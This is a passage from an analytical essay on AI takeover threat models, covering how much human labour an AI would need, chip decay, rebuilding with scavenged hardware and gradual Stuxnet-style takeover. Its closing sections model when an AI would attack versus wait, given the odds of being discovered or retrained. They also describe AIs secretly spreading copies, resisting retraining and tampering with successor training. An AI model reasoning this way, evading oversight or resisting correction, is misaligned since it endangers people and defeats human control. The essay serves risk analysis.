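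TSMC's experience in Arizona gives each side some support. In 2023 the company delayed production there, said it couldn't find enough skilled workers and sent technicians from Taiwan. By late 2024 the factory was reportedly producing as high a share of working chips as comparable ones in Taiwan. The knowledge moved to another continent in a few years, but it moved with people who could show others what to do, and an AI that killed those people first couldn't learn from them.

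Collier also asked about the supply chain. There is plenty of money in training an AI to run a chip factory, but less in training one for each of the thousands of minor products the factory depends on. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to fill these gaps. She compares them to language models, where a single kind of model learned to write essays, hold conversations and program after programmers had automated arithmetic and chess with specialised software. The comparison gives her view some support, but language models could learn from an enormous amount of existing text, and no similar record exists of how people use their hands.

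### How many people an AI economy needs

Lee thinks companies will automate 95% to 99% of a job and hire a person for the rest. A simple machine bolted to the floor is cheaper and more durable than a humanoid robot, and it can do most of the work if someone brings it the parts. Since this system of machines and workers then grows together, the economy could keep needing people for a long time.

This led the two to a weaker milestone than full self-sufficiency. Cotra described an AI population that relied on people for unskilled physical work. These workers would wear cameras to show the AI what they were doing and earpieces to hear its instructions. They wouldn't need special training, because the AI would have the expertise. Lee thought this could be possible a decade or more before robots could do everything, although he hoped people wouldn't put up with it. The arrangement would also give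 the AI a detailed record of manual work, which would help it do without people later.

Cotra and Lee disagreed about how many people an AI would need. Cotra suggested that millions of robots might need only thousands of people. Lee expected tens of millions, though he admitted he didn't know the exact number. Many of the remaining tasks are in places like mines, forests, telephone poles and the crawl spaces under buildings. If an AI needs a material from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine.

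Some arithmetic shows why both numbers are possible. The world has about 3.6 billion workers, so if machines did 99% of every job, the remaining 1% would still take 36 million full-time workers. But an AI wouldn't need every job. A commenter on *Stuxnet, not Skynet*, a 2023 LessWrong essay, pointed out that it could ignore films, medicine and food production, and automate only things like computers, transport, mining and weapons. It would still need food production for as long as it had human workers.

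Distance further increases the number of people needed. A remote site that needs one person for ten minutes a day still needs a person nearby. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes about five workers, so 100,000 such sites would need about half a million people. An AI could reduce this number by grouping its industry in a few places or sending repair teams by air, but stoppages would last longer.

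Cotra guesses that today's AIs depend on tens of millions of people, and Lee agrees. Cotra wants researchers to estimate the number properly and track it over time, because it affects what kind of takeover is possible.

| People the AI needs | Share of the world's population |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 1 in 820 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 82,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 8.2 million |

An AI that needed 10 million people would have to keep something like the workforce of a medium-sized country alive and obedient, while one that needed a thousand could look for volunteers. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo underground in 1995, had about 10,000 members in Japan alone. Cotra says that a small group of coerced people or willing defectors becomes a very important part of the danger once the number needed falls to thousands or hundreds. But the helpers would have to be in the right places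 and keep working after the attack.

### What would change their minds

Over the next two or three years, Cotra and Lee would both watch how many humanoid robots companies are making and how capable the robots are. Cotra would also like a graph of progress in robotic hands, while Lee is particularly interested in cost and ease of repair. Cotra would expect the robot route to take longer if general-purpose robot software stopped improving. Lee said a rapid rise in the number of humanoids would suggest he was wrong, even if the robots were not very good.

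By that standard, the evidence has since shifted towards Cotra's view, because shipments of humanoid robots nearly quadrupled in a year. However, few of those robots went to factories or warehouses.

They would interpret progress in specialised machines differently. Cotra would count any automation of the AI supply chain as progress, whatever the robots look like. Better specialised machines would not impress Lee if few companies were buying humanoids, because he expects each specialised machine to still need a person beside it. Waymo fits his description so far. It has removed the driver from the car, but Stumpf notes that expanding the fleet also takes remote operators. The number of cars each operator can look after matters most for Lee's argument, because the number of people could keep falling without ever reaching zero.

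### Starting again with scavenged chips

All of this assumes that an AI needs a working industrial economy on the day people disappear. Some people who worry about AI think it could start with much less. In one online exchange, a proponent of this view imagined that everyone had died and the only AI left was as clever as John von Neumann, ran on one chip connected to a solar panel, and controlled two robots. Whenever the robots found another chip and panel, the AI could start another copy of itself. The robots could also repair each other and build more robots from scrap.

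The sceptic in the exchange replied that the machines would stop working within weeks or months. Electricity grids would fail within days without people to run them, and nothing else could happen without power. The sceptic thought AI would need at least 300 to 3,000 years to become able to keep producing robots, unless it had automated the economy first.

The proponent pointed out that the AI in the example didn't use the grid. Solar panels can last 30 years. Many home solar systems shut down when the grid does, but a good engineer could work around that with car batteries and ordinary parts. The sceptic then conceded that such an AI could rebuild, although slowly and with difficulty.

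So the two had mostly been imagining different starting points. The sceptic also expected the first dangerous AIs to need far more computing power than a single chip. By the earlier estimate, a frontier model needs about 64 H100 chips just to hold its weights, and those chips use about 90 kilowatts. A typical solar panel produces 400 watts in full sun but only about 80 watts on average, so the AI would need over 1,100 panels, plus roughly 20 electric-car batteries to run at night. Two robots would take a long time to collect and connect all that. An AI that had prepared one small data centre beside a solar farm would already have this equipment, and by Karnofsky's figures the same chips could run about 200 copies of the AI.

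The next problem is how long the chips would last. The proponent said decades, if the AI kept them cool and free of dust. But when Meta was training a model on 16,384 H100 chips in 2024, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted the work about 200 times in 54 days, which corresponds to 8% or 9% of the chips per year. Some of those chips probably still worked after a restart, and gentler use would reduce faults. If an AI inherited 10 million chips and lost 9% of them every year, it would have about 90,000 left after 50 years and about 800 after a century.

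That gives the AI several decades to make a new chip, which is enough if the proponent is right but far too little if the sceptic's estimate of 300 years is closer. The proponent argued that the existing chip industry is a misleading model because companies have designed it to be cheap rather than simple. Today's most advanced factories print patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, using some of the most complicated machines ever built. An AI could draw the patterns with electron beams instead. Electron-beam machines are precise and much easier to build, but so slow that a factory might need millions of them. The cost would bankrupt a human company, but an AI with no competitors could accept it.

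It would still need very pure silicon, chemicals, vacuum pumps and a lot of electricity, and it would have to recover the tacit knowledge of the people who had made them. Nobody has tried to build such a simplified industry, so the estimates on both sides are guesses. The exchange does weaken the claim that an AI would certainly destroy itself by killing everyone early, though its odds of survival might still be poor.

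### Waiting for the economy to be automated

Most versions of the story avoid that gamble by having the AI wait. *Stuxnet, not Skynet* takes its name from the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges while technicians saw normal readings on their screens. In the essay, an AI that advises an AI company on research gains control of the company without anyone noticing. It secretly installs copies of itself at rival companies and supplies all of them with discoveries. Then it persuades one of the companies to let it build useful robots, which spread through the economy because they are profitable. It may also start a war to make countries automate faster. According to the essay, "the hard part of killing humanity at this point is automating the economy". If the AI killed everyone sooner, it would be left with power stations and factories that need human workers.

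A commenter replied that people would be quite happy to help with this part. The sceptic in the rebuilding exchange also expects a successful takeover to be gradual, like Stalin's rise. Stalin already held a powerful position in the Communist Party, made and broke alliances over several years, and took over a state others had built.

Waiting gives people time to notice and respond. Another commenter on *Stuxnet, not Skynet* argued that the story supports controlling how people use AI rather than how intelligent it is. If people or trustworthy AIs kept control of robot factories, armed drones and laboratories, the plan would never reach its last step. That would work only if the controllers recognised the dangerous machines in advance, and in this story those machines are ordinary robots that everyone wants to buy.

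An AI also can't be certain that it no longer needs people until they are gone. It could rehearse by running a remote mine or a whole island without human workers, which would look like an ordinary trial of automation. But people would also learn from a successful trial how close AI was to self-sufficiency.

For the AI, the greatest risk of waiting is that its developers may change its goals or replace it. A commenter on *Contra EY* thought an AI facing this risk would prefer to attack early, even though it would probably fail to rebuild the economy, because it would certainly fail at its goals if people retrained it. Another commenter replied that the AI might accept retraining if its chance of surviving alone was low enough, since a friendlier version of itself might still pursue some of the same goals.

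The choice depends on the odds. Suppose an AI that attacked today would have a 10% chance of surviving and rebuilding, and one that waited until it was self-sufficient would have a 90% chance. If people have a probability d of discovering or retraining it in each year, waiting n years gives it a chance of

0.9 × (1 − d)ⁿ,

and waiting is better as long as this exceeds 10%.

| Chance of discovery or retraining per year | Longest wait that beats attacking now |
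|---|---|
| 2% | 109 years |
| 10% | 21 years |
| 30% | 6 years |
| 50% | 3 years |

With these assumed odds, an AI would wait the 30 years in *Contra EY* only if it could keep the risk below about 7% a year. For Cotra's 10 years, the limit is about 20% a year. Better monitoring would therefore catch more of the AIs that wait, but it could also make others attack before they were ready. Such an attack would probably not secure the AI's survival, but it could still kill a great many people.

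AI companies now replace their leading models every few months, so no current model could expect to wait even three years unless its successors shared its goals. This is why Sable, and Agent-5's predecessor in *AI 2027*, interfere with the training of their successors. If developers could prevent a model from passing on its goals, an AI that needed human help for ten years would have little to gain by waiting.
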